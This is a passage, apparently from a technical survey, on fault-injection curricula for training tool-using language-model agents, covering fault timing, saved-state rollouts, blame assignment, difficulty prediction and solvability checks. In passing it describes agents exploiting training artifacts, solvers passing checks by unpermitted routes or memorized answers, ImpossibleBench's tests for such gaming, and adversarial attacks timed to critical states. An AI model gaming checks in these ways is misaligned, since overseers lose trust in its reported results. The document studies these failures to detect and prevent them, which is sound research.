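The archive for the flight example has this weakness because its axes describe the fault rather than the agent's response. A better axis would be the recovery the fault requires. F1 requires a retry, F2 a different tool, and F3 checking the fare again. The payment timeout requires checking whether the charge went through before paying again. F5 requires no recovery. Sorting the archive this way also shows a gap, since none of its faults require the agent to ask the traveller for missing information.

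A trainer could label each fault by how the reference solver succeeds under it. The labels would be imperfect, since the solver may take unnecessary steps and there may be more than one way to recover. A more direct test is to train a copy of the agent on one fault and measure its success under another. If practice on "service unavailable" improves performance on "connection refused" just as much, the two faults belong in the same cell. Testing every pair this way would take too many rollouts, but a trainer could check a few doubtful ones.

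Varying a fault's wording still has some value. Li and colleagues warn that agents can overfit to surface patterns when their environments are too similar. For example, an agent that has seen only 503 errors may not recognize an outage that returns a blank page. The archive can store several versions of a fault in each cell, while counting coverage only by the kind of recovery.

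## When and where in a long task should a fault occur?

An archive can reserve cells for the late stages of a task, but a fault planned for a late stage often never occurs because the agent fails before reaching it. A trainer who wants an agent to practise handling late faults has to control when they occur.

### How often does an agent meet a fault?

Suppose every tool call has a 5% chance of a fault. The chance of at least one fault in n calls is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is 46% for the 12-call rebooking task and 87% for a 40-call task. About 60% of rollouts of the 40-call task contain two or more faults, so it is hard to tell which fault caused a failure. Lowering the rate to 1.5% per call would reduce the chance of at least one fault in the 40-call task to about 45%.

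A constant rate also produces fewer faults in the later stages of a task. Suppose an agent gets through each step of a 40-step task with probability 0.98, and a failed step ends the rollout. It reaches step 40 only about 45% of the time. If the trainer plans one fault per rollout at a random step, 91% of the faults planned for the first ten steps occur, but only 50% of those planned for the last ten. The rollouts that get that far also tend to come from easier tasks or the agent's better attempts.

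The trainer could compensate by planning a fault for step 40 about 2.2 times as often as one for step 1. But more than half of the rollouts with a fault planned for step 40 would end before it occurred.

### Choosing the moment and the place

The table compares five ways to time a fault in the rebooking task.

| Timing | Example | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Random step | Any of the 12 calls | Many faults hit calls that hardly matter |
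| Fixed stage | The first call of the task | The agent can learn when to expect trouble |
| A call the agent is known to make | The payment call | Tools that the agent needs only for recovery get no faults |
| Critical state | The point where the agent either rechecks the fare or pays | The trainer has to find out which states are critical |
| Just before an irreversible action | The last search before payment | Errors that begin much earlier get little practice |

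The simplest option is to time faults at random. For example, the ARE platform gives each tool in the Gaia2 benchmark a random failure probability, according to *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026).

*Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) always introduced the fault at the agent's first tool call. After the agent had written the call, the test program replaced one argument with a wrong but valid one, such as Manchester instead of London. In that case, the agent could discover the change only by noticing that the result was for the wrong city. Across 1,085 pairs of runs, the error rate was 52.4% without the change and 74.5% with it. A single early fault can therefore raise the error rate substantially, but the experiment can't show whether a later one would raise it more.

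A fault set for a fixed stage of a task can still occur at an unexpected point. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) set each fault to occur on the first suitable call at or after the step number equal to half the number of user turns. Because tasks usually need more calls than turns, the median fault occurred at step 3, while the reference solutions had a median of 7 calls.

Two of Kraishan's four fault types affected a single tool, chosen from the reference solution. They occurred in only 71% and 74% of runs because the agent didn't always call that tool. They also came later, at a median of step 5, compared with step 2 for the other two types. Differences between the fault types may therefore partly reflect their timing.

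Irreversible actions are easier to find automatically. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) uses them as checkpoints in a simulated retailer's back office, where they include refunds, cancellations and e-mails, and average 17 per run. In the flight example, a stale price just before the payment would test whether the agent checks the fare when a mistake is about to become expensive.

The trainer needs to choose a fault's location as carefully as its timing. As Mou, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *ToolHazard*, changing data has no effect unless the agent reads it. The trainer can record a few rollouts without faults, then place most faults in data that the agent read and some in the tools it needs after another fault.

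Faults can also affect a tool's description. *AgentPerturb* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared agents on clean and altered versions of the same tasks. Rewriting a tool's description lowered success about four times as much as adding or removing a tool. When a description is false, the tool still works and returns no error message, so the agent gets no sign that it has misunderstood the tool. This kind of fault is present from the first step but has no effect until the agent relies on the description.

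### Finding critical states

The idea of saving disturbances for the moments that matter comes from attacks on game-playing agents. Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, made small changes to the images that an agent saw, so that it would choose its least preferred action. They decided when to attack by measuring how strongly the agent preferred one action over another:

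c(s) = max over a of π(a | s) − min over a of π(a | s)

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the agent takes action a in state s. The attack took place only when c(s) reached a threshold β. In the table-tennis game Pong, the agent has little preference among actions while the ball is far away, but a strong one when it has to move the paddle to reach the ball. An attack at that point made it miss, while an attack with the ball far away did not affect the score.

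Across five Atari games, this method reduced the agents' rewards as much as attacking at every step did, but it attacked at only about 25% of steps on average.

The formula works poorly for language models. A language model can write so many actions that the least likely one always has a probability near zero, so c(s) is roughly the probability of the most likely action. That probability is high whenever the next step is obvious, such as reading the old reservation at the start, even if a mistake there would be easy to correct.

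A more useful measure would compare the consequences of a few plausible actions:

K(s) = max over a of p(s, a) − min over a of p(s, a)

where p(s, a) is the agent's chance of completing the task after taking action a in state s. Suppose a payment call has timed out and the agent has a tool for checking the charge. If it succeeds 90% of the time when it checks first and 40% when it pays again immediately, K is 0.5. If the agent can retry a failed reservation lookup now or later with equal success, K is zero. Estimating K takes several continuations for each action, so a trainer could do this only for selected states.

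A high K shows that the agent's choice matters, but the agent may already choose well. If it checks the charge every time, it has nothing to learn from a fault at that point.

### Where do failed runs go wrong?

Studies of failed trajectories suggest that serious mistakes often come early and stay hidden. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Failure as a Process*, examined 1,184 failed runs by coding agents. In half of them, the agent had made its decisive error by step 7. The median point at which a run became "unrecoverable" was around step 12, and the first visible sign of the error came around step 16. "Unrecoverable" means only that the agent didn't recover after that point, though recovery may have been possible. A language model drafted the labels, and two people checked each run and made the final decisions.

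Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, found a similar pattern in 95 failed runs by teams of agents. Most came from Who&When, a collection of failed runs in which people had marked the decisive step. The error began at a median of 18% of the way through a run, and the visible failure came a median of 67% of the run later. In 37 of 88 runs, the error began before the step that people had marked. A language model did the annotation, and Wang, Wen and colleagues did not measure its agreement with human annotators on the same questions.

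These results show that a test that ends soon after a fault would miss many of its effects. They don't show that early faults are the best ones for training, because most of the errors were the agents' own. Of the 95 errors, 40 were wrong decisions and 25 were invented facts, while only one came from the external environment.

In 68 of the 95 runs, something in the trajectory contradicted the error before the run failed, but the agents acted on it in only 7. This suggests that agents should practise noticing contradictions, for example by seeing a stale price early in a task and the correct one a few calls later.

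### Continuing from a saved state

Instead of waiting for the agent to reach a late step, the trainer can save a state there and reuse it:

1. Run the agent up to step k, then save the environment and the conversation.
2. Continue several times from copies of the saved state, with the fault.
3. Continue the same number of times from other copies, without the fault.
4. Subtract the success rate with the fault from the success rate without it.

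The continuations share the same past, so differences between them come from the fault and from chance in the remaining steps. Separate full rollouts can also differ in what the agent did before the fault. When Kraishan ran the same model twice on the same task without faults, the two runs ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time. A trainer who compared one faulty run with one clean run would blame the fault for many differences it didn't cause.

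Canale and Soulis use the same design to measure the effect of a repair. They restore a failed run to the state before a chosen step, replace the agent's action, and let the agent continue five times. They also replay the original action from the same state and let the agent continue five times. They subtract the second success rate from the first to account for how often the agent would have recovered without the repair. For a fault curriculum, the trainer would change the tool's response instead of the agent's action.

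Starting from a saved state saves many tool calls when the fault comes late. Suppose a trainer wants eight continuations with a fault at step 30 of a 40-call task and eight without one. Sixteen complete rollouts take 640 calls, and in the earlier example only 56% of them would reach step 30. With a saved state, the first 29 calls happen once and the last 11 happen 16 times, for a total of 205. For a fault at step 3, the total is 610, so the saving is small.

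The measured difference still does not show how valuable a fault is for training, because an unsolvable fault such as F4 would produce the largest difference.

Saved trajectories can also provide examples for imitation. *PALADIN* (2025) cuts recorded trajectories at the point where a tool fails and has a stronger model write the recovery. The agent can copy these recoveries even if it never recovers by itself, but they don't adapt to its own mistakes.

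### When do saved states mislead?

A saved state can be incomplete. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) saved 24 states in an environment where tools failed at random. They continued each state with a scripted policy, both in the original run and from restored copies. The copies diverged from the original in 9 of the 24 states at a 5% failure rate, and in 20 at a 20% rate, because the saved data did not include the position in the sequence of random numbers that determined which calls would fail. When they restored that position too, all 24 states matched.

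The copies had agreed in every case, so comparing them with one another would not have revealed the problem. A trainer needs to compare at least some copies with the original run. The divergence didn't change the final grades in this experiment, but the scripted policy always retried correctly, and a language model might have reacted differently.

The conversation and the environment also have to match. Suppose the agent has paid twice, and the trainer deletes the second payment from the conversation but leaves both charges in the database. The agent then faces a situation that no real rollout could produce. To test what would have happened without the second payment, the trainer has to restore both the conversation and the database to a point before that payment.

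Saved states also become outdated as the agent learns. If the current agent would repeat each recorded action with probability 0.95, it would repeat all 29 actions before step 30 only 23% of the time. Different actions can still lead to an equivalent state, but an agent that now compares both searches before choosing a flight may never again reach the payment stage with only one price. The trainer should therefore regularly replace saved states with ones from the current agent.

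An agent also needs complete rollouts to learn precautions. If training always starts just before the payment, the agent can learn to recheck the fare there, but it can't learn to find a second flight earlier in case the first becomes unavailable. Restarting also doesn't correct mistakes made before the restart point. Wang, Wen and colleagues judged that restoring the agent to just before the error would have been enough in only 35 of their 95 runs. In 56, the problem lay in the plan, the task description or a stopping rule, so the agent would probably have failed again.

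Restarting from a saved state requires a simulated environment in which the trainer can reverse every effect. Restoring an agent's conversation doesn't reverse a charge to a real credit card, and the restored agent might pay again.

### How long should a fault last?

A transient fault clears after a while, a persistent fault lasts for the rest of the task, and a delayed fault happens early but has no visible effect until later. *Bench2Robust* (2026) separates cases where the agent can retry, cases where it has to switch tools, and cases where nothing works. It also notes that a sensible retry can earn a low reward just because the fault persisted.

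The agent often can't tell from an error message whether a fault will clear. Suppose half of all search outages are persistent, and the rest have a 50% chance of clearing at each retry. The table shows what the agent can infer from each failed retry.

| Failed retries so far | Chance that the outage is persistent | Chance that the next retry works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 25% |
| 1 | 67% | 17% |
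| 2 | 80% | 10% |
| 3 | 89% | 6% |

An agent trained on this mixture has a reason to retry once or twice and then use the partner search. It could learn to keep retrying if every outage in training cleared quickly, or never to retry if none did. The curriculum should therefore vary how long outages last while keeping the first error message the same.

The trainer also has to decide whether to measure a fault's duration in tool calls or in time. If an outage lasts for three calls to the affected tool, the agent can end it by retrying quickly, but if it lasts for 30 seconds, the agent does better to wait or work on something else. Measuring in time is closer to a real outage, but it requires a simulated clock so that faults aren't effectively shorter for a slower model.

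For delayed faults, the important interval is when the agent could still discover the problem. He et al. accept a fault for their tests only if some permitted sequence of calls can reveal the truth before the agent first uses the false information. The same rule would suit training because it excludes faults that the agent could discover only after acting on the false information, though it doesn't ensure that the agent will check.

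### Which step should get the blame?

Delayed faults are especially hard to learn from with GRPO, because every action in a failed rollout gets the same negative advantage. Suppose call 5 of the rebooking task should reserve a seat, but the tool reports success without reserving it. Another traveller takes the seat after call 8, and the agent finds out when the booking fails at call 11. Training then discourages all 12 calls equally, although the agent's only mistake was not checking the reservation during calls 6 to 8.

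Language models are unreliable at finding the mistake in a transcript. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025), which introduced Who&When, found that models had trouble locating the exact step in long logs, and *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) puts the best accuracy on that task at about 14%. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) describes human labels as costly and often ambiguous. In a fault curriculum, the trainer already knows when the fault occurred but still has to find where the agent could have recovered.

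Shah's method does this by returning to a step, letting the same agent choose again and continue from there, and repeating the process several times to see how often the outcome improves. In the missing reservation example, we assume the agent has a 10% chance of checking at each of calls 6, 7 and 8, and always completes the booking if it discovers the problem in time.

| Agent continues from just before | Chance of success |
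|---|---|
| Any of calls 1 to 6 | 27% |
| Call 7 | 19% |
| Call 8 | 10% |
| Any of calls 9 to 12 | 0% |

Shah picks the latest step from which restarting still clearly improves the outcome, which is call 8. After that, the agent can no longer save the booking. Shah does not pick the step with the largest improvement, since calls 1 to 6 would tie. The first five have nothing to do with the mistake, but they score highly because restarting there also gives the agent another chance at calls 6 to 8.

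This rule needs many continuations when recovery is rare. With eight continuations from call 8, there is a 43% chance that none succeeds, in which case the trainer would place the last opportunity too early.

It also identifies only one step, but some failures require two mistakes. Suppose the booking fails only if the agent skips the check and chooses a flight with a single free seat. Correcting either mistake would prevent the failure, so testing them separately makes each look fully responsible. Shah divides the blame with Shapley values, which average the effect of each step over different combinations of the other steps. In an example with two equally responsible steps, the method gave them values of 0.44 and 0.45 and gave an irrelevant third step a value near zero. Shah tested both methods only on constructed examples with known answers, not on real agent failures.

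Unplanned faults can distort the results of any of these methods. Wang, Wen and colleagues found that in 26 of the 58 hand-built Who&When runs, a content filter at the model provider stopped the coordinating agent. In 25 of those runs, the surrounding program then produced a final answer that no agent had written. The original labels named an agent other than the coordinator as the cause in 21 of those 25. A trainer should log such crashes and exclude them, or it will penalize the agent for them.

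Once the trainer has found the last opportunity to recover, training can start from a state saved at that point. In the reservation example, GRPO would then spread the credit over calls 8 to 12 instead of all 12, so the check would stand out more. But only 57% of groups of eight would contain both a success and a failure, compared with 92% for complete rollouts, which give the agent three chances to check. Starting just before call 6 keeps all three chances and leaves out the first five calls, which didn't matter.

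## How can a fault's training value be estimated from few runs?

A trainer that ranks faults by learnability or regret must estimate the agent's success rate p under each fault from a few expensive rollouts. With n independent rollouts, the standard error of the estimate is √(p(1 − p)/n). For eight rollouts at p = 0.5, this is 0.18, so a fault that the agent handles half the time can easily look like one it handles a third of the time.

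Rare successes are harder to measure. At p = 0.05, there is a 66% chance that all eight rollouts fail, which makes the fault look the same as F4, the payment outage. Eight straight failures are compatible with a success rate as high as 31% at 95% confidence. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success at p = 0.05, the trainer would need 59 rollouts. Discarding such a fault can waste useful training signal, because GRPO gives a single success among eight rollouts an advantage of +2.65.

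The learnability estimate is also too low on average. If p is the success rate measured over n rollouts, the expected value of p(1 − p) is the true learnability times (1 − 1/n). This bias doesn't affect the ranking when every fault gets eight rollouts, but a fault with only two gets half its true score on average. Multiplying each score by n/(n − 1) removes the bias.

### How many rollouts does a reliable ranking take?

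Guo and colleagues prove a bound on how often GenEnv's reward puts two kinds of task in the wrong order. Let Δ₁ and Δ₂ be the distances of their true success rates from the target of 0.5, with Δ₁ the smaller. After at least n rollouts of each, the chance that the closer one fails to get the higher reward is at most

4 · exp(−(2/9)(Δ₂ − Δ₁)²n)

The distance is 0.05 for F2, the search outage, and 0.30 for F3, the stale price. Reducing the error bound to 5% takes 316 rollouts of each fault, or about 7,600 tool calls to rank two faults. The true error, calculated exactly from the binomial distribution, is much smaller. Both the table and the bound count ties as errors.

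| Rollouts per fault | GenEnv's bound | Exact chance of error |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.78 | 48% |
| 8 | 3.58 | 28% |
| 16 | 3.20 | 11% |
| 24 | 2.87 | 4.7% |
| 316 | 0.05 | Under 0.01% |

A probability can't exceed 1, so the bound gives no information below 100 rollouts. It is loose partly because the proof treats the ranking as safe only if both estimates fall within a third of the gap, here 0.083, of their true values. Many larger errors are harmless. For example, if F3 fails all eight times, its estimate is 0.20 too low, but this only makes F2 look better by comparison. Allowing errors of up to half the gap would alone cut the requirement from 316 rollouts to 141. The bound is also loose because the proof adds up the chances of an error in either direction for either fault, using an inequality that has to hold for any success rate.

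Even the exact figures show that faults closer together are hard to rank. F1, the timeout, is 0.40 from the target, only 0.10 further than F3. With eight rollouts each, there is a 42% chance that F3 fails to rank above F1. A trainer with a small budget therefore can't rely on fresh rollouts alone and has to make better use of the data it already has.

### Reusing training rollouts

Ordinary training groups already provide success rates without extra runs. New results are hard to combine with older ones, which come from a weaker version of the agent.

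Qu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Can Prompt Difficulty be Online Predicted for Accelerating RL Finetuning*, do this for language models that learn to solve mathematics problems. Their method, MoPPS, keeps a Beta distribution for each problem. This is a curve over the possible success rates, set by two numbers, a and b, that work like counts of successes and failures. Its mean is a/(a + b). Both counts start at 1, which makes all success rates equally likely. After a group of k rollouts with s successes, the update is

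a ← λa + (1 − λ)a₀ + s

b ← λb + (1 − λ)b₀ + (k − s)

where a₀ and b₀ are the starting values and λ, between 0 and 1, discounts the old results.

Suppose the counts for F2 are 12 and 14, a mean of 0.46, when the agent learns to use the partner search. It then succeeds in three full groups of eight. Without discounting, the estimate rises only to 0.72, and with λ = 0.5 it reaches 0.86. But this discount also caps the record's weight at 16 rollouts, so the estimate stays noisy however long training lasts.

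MoPPS chooses problems by Thompson sampling, drawing one random success rate from each problem's distribution and training on the problems whose draws are closest to 0.5. A problem with little data has a wide distribution, so its draw sometimes lands near 0.5 and MoPPS tries it again.

MoPPS updates its estimate for a problem only after training on it, so the estimate doesn't change while the problem goes unused. Discounting every fault's record in every round would work better for a fault curriculum, because it would lead the curriculum to select neglected faults again, much as the staleness term does for levels in prioritized level replay.

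The agent has no recorded runs under a new fault. *ThinkPrior* (2026) starts the estimate from another model's verified answers. In the flight example, the trainer could use the reference solver's stored runs, although the solver's success rate under F2 is twice the agent's.

### Borrowing results from related faults

A catalogue of five faults for each of 1,000 tasks has 5,000 task-fault pairs, and the agent will meet most of them only a few times. A hierarchical model pools results from families of related faults. It estimates each family's average training value and how much the faults within it differ, then moves each fault's estimate toward that average. The more results a fault has, the less its estimate moves.

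Suppose earlier search outages suggest starting counts of 9 successes and 11 failures for a new one, and its first eight rollouts all fail. The estimated success rate falls to 0.32. With starting counts of 1 and 1, it would have fallen to 0.10, and the trainer might have dropped the fault. However, this method depends on grouping faults into the right families. If the family were "all outages", it would include F4, whose estimate would still be 0.15 after 40 straight failures. Grouping faults by the recovery they require would avoid this.

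The model can also separate the effect of the task from that of the fault. If the agent rebooks the flight 95% of the time without faults and 45% of the time under F2, the fault reduces the odds of success from 19 to 0.82, a factor of 23. If the same outage has the same effect on the odds in a harder task that the agent normally completes half the time, its success rate will fall to about 4%. A fault that is ideal for training in one task can therefore make another nearly impossible, and a single score for "search outage" would not show this difference.

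A trained predictor can estimate a problem's success rate from its description. GPS, introduced by Qu, Wang and colleagues (2026) in *Small Generalizable Prompt Predictive Models Can Steer Efficient RL Post-Training*, is a small model that predicts this rate from the problem's text and the training history of all problems. It compresses the history into a summary of the learner's current ability, so a result on one problem changes the predictions for others. *Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization* (2026) trains a BERT model, a small text classifier, alongside the main model. This classifier filters out problems with predicted success rates near 0 or 1 before any rollouts.

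The predictor could take a fault's type, place, time, severity and duration directly as inputs. Relying on a text description alone would be risky, because "search is unavailable" and "payment is unavailable" are nearly the same sentence, but one tool may have a substitute when the other doesn't. The predictor would therefore also need the available substitutes as an input.

### Stopping early

The trainer can skip a problem's remaining rollouts when the first few all end the same way. *SPEED-RL* (2025) runs a few screening rollouts for each problem and generates the rest only if the success rate isn't close to 0% or 100%.

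Early stopping can save less than it seems to. Suppose the trainer runs four rollouts on each of the five flight faults and runs four more only if the results are mixed. This takes 5.5 rollouts per fault on average instead of 8, a saving of 31%. But it also misses 27% of the groups that would have been mixed after eight rollouts, mainly under F1 and F3, where the first success or failure often comes late. The number of mixed groups per rollout therefore rises by only 6%. If the catalogue had five more impossible faults like F4, it would rise by 23%, so early stopping is most useful when many faults are impossible.

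The trainer should keep the results of the groups it stopped. Under F3, groups that pass the screening have an average success rate of 34% in their first four rollouts, although the true rate is 20%. Recording only those groups would make the fault look easier than it is.

The trainer can vary how many rollouts each fault gets. *CurES* (2025) sets the number for each problem using the mean of that problem's Beta distribution. In a run with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (2026) found that only a minority of problems were repeatedly selected for more rollouts, and these tended to be of intermediate difficulty.

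### How much has difficulty prediction saved?

The evidence comes mostly from mathematics, where each attempt is a single written answer. The usual baseline is dynamic sampling, which runs full groups of attempts on extra problems and discards the groups whose rewards are all equal. This measures the rewards directly, but uses compute on the discarded groups. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks in the MoPPS and GPS papers, with the number of rollouts or the training time.

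| Selection method | MoPPS paper, 1.5B model | MoPPS paper, 7B model | GPS paper, 1.5B model | GPS paper, 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 48.6%, 737,000 rollouts | 59.3%, 287,000 rollouts | 54.9%, 16 hours | 65.5%, 40 hours |
| MoPPS | 51.8%, 737,000 rollouts | 62.2%, 287,000 rollouts | 55.4%, 17 hours | 65.9%, 42 hours |
| GPS | Not tested | Not tested | 56.5%, 16 hours | 67.4%, 49 hours |
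| Dynamic sampling | 52.0%, 2,933,000 rollouts | 62.4%, 1,147,000 rollouts | 56.5%, 30 hours | 67.0%, 77 hours |

In the first paper, MoPPS nearly matched dynamic sampling with a quarter of the rollouts and beat uniform selection by about three points. In the second, it beat uniform selection by only about half a point. Its lead may have been larger in the first paper partly because training with uniform selection collapsed partway through. The second paper also used 40,300 training problems, so a separate record for each problem probably had too little data to be very useful. GPS, which shares results between problems, did better there. *Prompts Live on an Arc* (Okonkwo, Nomand and colleagues, 2026), an unreviewed preprint, also reports a modest gain for MoPPS of 0.9 points over uniform selection with the same number of rollouts.

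Estimates need updating as the model learns. When Qu and colleagues measured every problem once before training and never updated the results, the model learned well at first but its accuracy later fell. Starting MoPPS from those measurements and then updating them took 60,000 more rollouts than starting without them, and gave nearly the same final accuracy (51.7% versus 51.8%).

### Surrogates and failure predictors

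Predicting results to avoid running the agent is an older idea. Bhatt, Tjanaka and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Surrogate Assisted Generation of Environments*, trained a neural network to predict how an agent would behave in a new maze or video-game level. Such a stand-in for real runs is called a surrogate. Their method, DSAGE, works in a loop:

1. Search for varied, high-scoring levels using only the surrogate's predictions.
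2. Run the real agent on the levels found.
3. Add the results to the surrogate's training data, retrain it, and search again.

The second step is essential because the search tends to select levels that the surrogate overestimates. DSAGE evaluated a fixed agent, so its old data stayed valid. If the agent were still learning, the trainer would have to discount old results here too.

If an agent fails catastrophically once in 10,000 attempts on average, 10,000 random tests have a 37% chance of finding no failures, which would leave a failure predictor with none to learn from. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, instead trained the predictor on failures of weaker agents, such as earlier versions of the same agent, and used it to choose tests for the final agent. This found failures far faster than random testing in simulated driving and humanoid control.

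A fault curriculum produces the same kind of data, because its logs record every failure by earlier checkpoints. A predictor trained on these logs could learn which combinations of faults led those checkpoints to pay twice, and direct more tests to those combinations. The predictor would miss failures that only the newer agent makes. For example, an agent that has learned to retry quickly may pay twice in situations where an earlier checkpoint gave up.

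### Correcting for oversampling

Once the trainer draws dangerous faults more often than they really occur, the raw failure rate no longer predicts how the agent will do in use. Importance weighting corrects this. Each rollout under fault θ gets the weight

w(θ) = q(θ) / s(θ)

where q(θ) is how often the fault really occurs and s(θ) how often the trainer draws it.

Suppose search outages affect 1% of real bookings but 30% of test rollouts. The agent fails 55% of the time during an outage and 5% of the time otherwise, so its raw failure rate in testing is 20%. Weighting the outage rollouts by 1/30 and the others by 1.41 gives an estimate of 5.5%, the correct failure rate for real use.

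Weighting can't correct for a fault that the trainer never draws, and it makes the estimate unstable when the trainer draws a fault too rarely. For example, if a fault occurs in 1% of real bookings but the failure predictor wrongly marks it as safe, it may appear in only 0.01% of tests. Its weight is then 100, and a single failure can change the estimate greatly. Mixing in some random draws limits how large the weights can get.

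Applying the same weights to the policy updates would largely cancel the extra emphasis on dangerous faults, which was the reason for drawing them more often. It usually makes more sense to weight only the evaluation.

### Why chosen faults look better than they are

Picking the highest of many noisy scores partly selects for luck, as it does in an archive. Suppose 200 faults are all as easy as F1, with a success rate of 0.90 and a learnability of 0.09. After eight rollouts on each, the agent will have failed three or more times on about eight of them by chance. The ten highest learnability estimates will average about 0.22, although the true value for every fault is 0.09.

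The same effect can make training look successful when it isn't. The agent's measured success rate on the ten chosen faults is about 64%. If the agent trains on these faults and is tested again, it will seem to have improved from 64% to 90% even if it has learned nothing. The chosen faults therefore need fresh rollouts to confirm that they are useful and to measure progress. The next training group can provide these rollouts, so the check doesn't have to add any runs. Pooling also helps, because it pulls extreme scores back toward the family average.

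Discarding groups whose rewards are all equal, by contrast, doesn't favour lucky results in the update, because their advantages were already zero.

### When is scoring worth its cost?

Instead of scoring faults, the trainer can spend the same rollouts on more random ones. In the flight example, 52% of random groups are mixed, compared with 91% when the trainer knows to choose F2 and F3. Each chosen group therefore replaces about 1.75 random ones, which saves about six rollouts. Scoring all five faults with eight rollouts each takes 40 rollouts. If the trainer uses these only for scoring, it needs about seven chosen groups on the same task to save as many rollouts as scoring used, and the scores have to stay accurate throughout.

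Agents often train on each task only a few times. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents*, Wu, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained travel-planning agents on 1,000 tasks for five epochs, so each task came up only five times. Separate scoring runs for every task would not have been worthwhile in that set-up, but scores that the trainer shares across tasks or collects from training rollouts could be.

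The number of rollouts also doesn't capture all the resources that training uses. Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, argue that the right measure is the total resources needed to reach a given level of performance. In earlier measurements they cite, rollouts took roughly 70% to over 90% of the time for a training step, while they measured 49% to 58% in their own tests. A selection method can also make rollouts longer. With the 7B model, GPS took nine hours more than uniform selection because the model wrote longer answers, and the paper doesn't report what uniform selection would have achieved with the extra time. Of the 80 methods that Gholipour and colleagues compare, only 12 report both using fewer resources per rollout and needing fewer rollouts.

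In one of the few tests with tool-using agents, Wu and colleagues compared ordinary GRPO with DAPO, a variant that discards groups whose rewards are all equal.

| Model size | Success with GRPO | Success with DAPO | GPU hours, GRPO | GPU hours, DAPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 30.1% | 36.9% | 164 | 183 |
| 3B | 48.2% | 45.6% | 176 | 184 |
| 7B | 62.8% | 58.4% | 368 | 390 |

Filtering helped the smallest model and hurt the other two, while taking 5% to 12% more GPU time in every case. The paper's explanation is that stronger models explore well enough without it. The rewards may also have mattered, because all three models received partial credit, which makes groups with identical rewards less common. The 7B model's reward was the most detailed, so filtering probably had the fewest such groups to remove. Filtering would have more potential benefit with a final reward of only 0 or 1, as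 in the flight example.

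## How are unsolvable and unrealistic faults kept out?

If an agent fails all eight rollouts under a fault, the failures don't show whether the fault is impossible for any agent or only too hard for this one so far. They also don't show whether the fault could happen in a real service, so a trainer has to check solvability and realism separately. The table gives an example of each combination for the flight task.

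| | Realistic | Unrealistic |
|---|---|---|
| Solvable | F2: the main search is down, but the partner search works | The search fails on every odd-numbered call |
| Unsolvable | F4: payment is down, with no alternative | The airline cancels each new booking as soon as the agent confirms it |

An agent can get around the failures on odd-numbered calls by making a throwaway call before each real one, but this habit is useless outside training. F4 could easily happen to a real traveller, but no sequence of actions leads to a booking. The self-cancelling booking is both unrealistic and unsolvable.

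Rutherford and colleagues call a level solvable if the robot can reach the goal. That definition is too weak for tool faults. For example, each of the two indistinguishable payment timeouts has a sequence of actions that works, but the agent can't tell which sequence it needs. For training, a solvable fault should also let the agent find out during the task what it needs to know.

### Checking that a fault can be solved

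A solvability check can accept a fault that no agent can solve (a false positive) or reject one that an agent could have solved (a false negative).

The check that takes the least compute is a rule that allows only faults that leave a fallback. For example, the fault catalogue could allow an outage of the main search only while the partner search is running. This takes no rollouts, but the fallback may not fit the task. If the traveller accepts only one airline and the partner search doesn't list it, the fault is unsolvable despite the rule. The rule also excludes an outage of both searches, even when the agent could still solve the task because the cancellation notice offers a replacement flight.

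A trainer can instead write a reference solution as a program and run it under the fault. The program has to include the recovery, because a solution to the undisturbed task would call the main search under F2 and stop. If the program passes the final check, at least one sequence of actions works. But it may rely on something the agent can't know, such as whether a timed-out charge went through.

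Running a second program that does nothing is a useful way to test a fault curriculum's final check. The recovery program should pass and the empty one should fail. If the empty one passes, the check is broken. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) used a similar control in *ImpossibleBench*, where they made coding tasks impossible by changing the tests. For repairs to real software projects, they ran the original correct solution and an empty one against the changed tests, and both should have failed. They removed 8.8% of one type of change and 3.4% of another because one of the two passed.

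Checking solvability with a stronger solver requires no handwritten recovery. *HERA* (Luo, Wen and colleagues, 2026) has a separate solver attempt each generated task with the same tools the agent will have, and keeps only the tasks the solver completes. PAIRED's antagonist serves a similar purpose, but it starts out as weak as the agent.

The remaining option is to have the agent itself attempt the task several times under each fault and discard the faults under which it never succeeds. Suppose a catalogue contains 20 impossible faults and 20 hard ones under which the agent succeeds 5% of the time. After eight attempts at each, the agent will have no successes under the 20 impossible faults and about 13 of the hard ones, so discarding all 33 would lose 13 useful faults. If a stronger solver succeeds half the time under the hard faults, it would fail all eight attempts under less than 1%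 of them.

| Check | False positives | False negatives |
|---|---|---|
| Fallback by construction | The fallback doesn't fit this task | The agent could have used a route the designer didn't foresee |
| Reference program | The program uses information the agent lacks | The program's recovery fails, but another would work |
| Stronger solver | The solver passes by a route that isn't permitted, or by luck | The fault is too hard for the solver |
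| Repeated attempts by the agent | The same as for the stronger solver | Common, because the agent is still learning |

*Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (Cheng, Cai and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on how often such checks are wrong. The researchers collected successful runs by three language models on the same tasks, then removed the tools that every successful run had used to make the tasks impossible. Human reviewers checked 283 of the altered tasks and confirmed that about 94% were impossible. The other 6% or so had been labelled impossible but were apparently still solvable.

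The error rate would probably be higher for a single outage. If all three models happened to use the main search and none needed the partner search, the method would treat the main search as essential and label F2 impossible. HERA reduces this risk with a "rescue" review, in which a language model looks for an unintended route that would still complete the task.

A solver's success doesn't always prove that a fault is solvable either. Cheng and colleagues found that several models gave correct answers without the necessary tools, which suggests that they had memorized the answers from the public datasets. The trainer should therefore inspect how the solver succeeded before accepting the fault.

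### Ranking by failure rate

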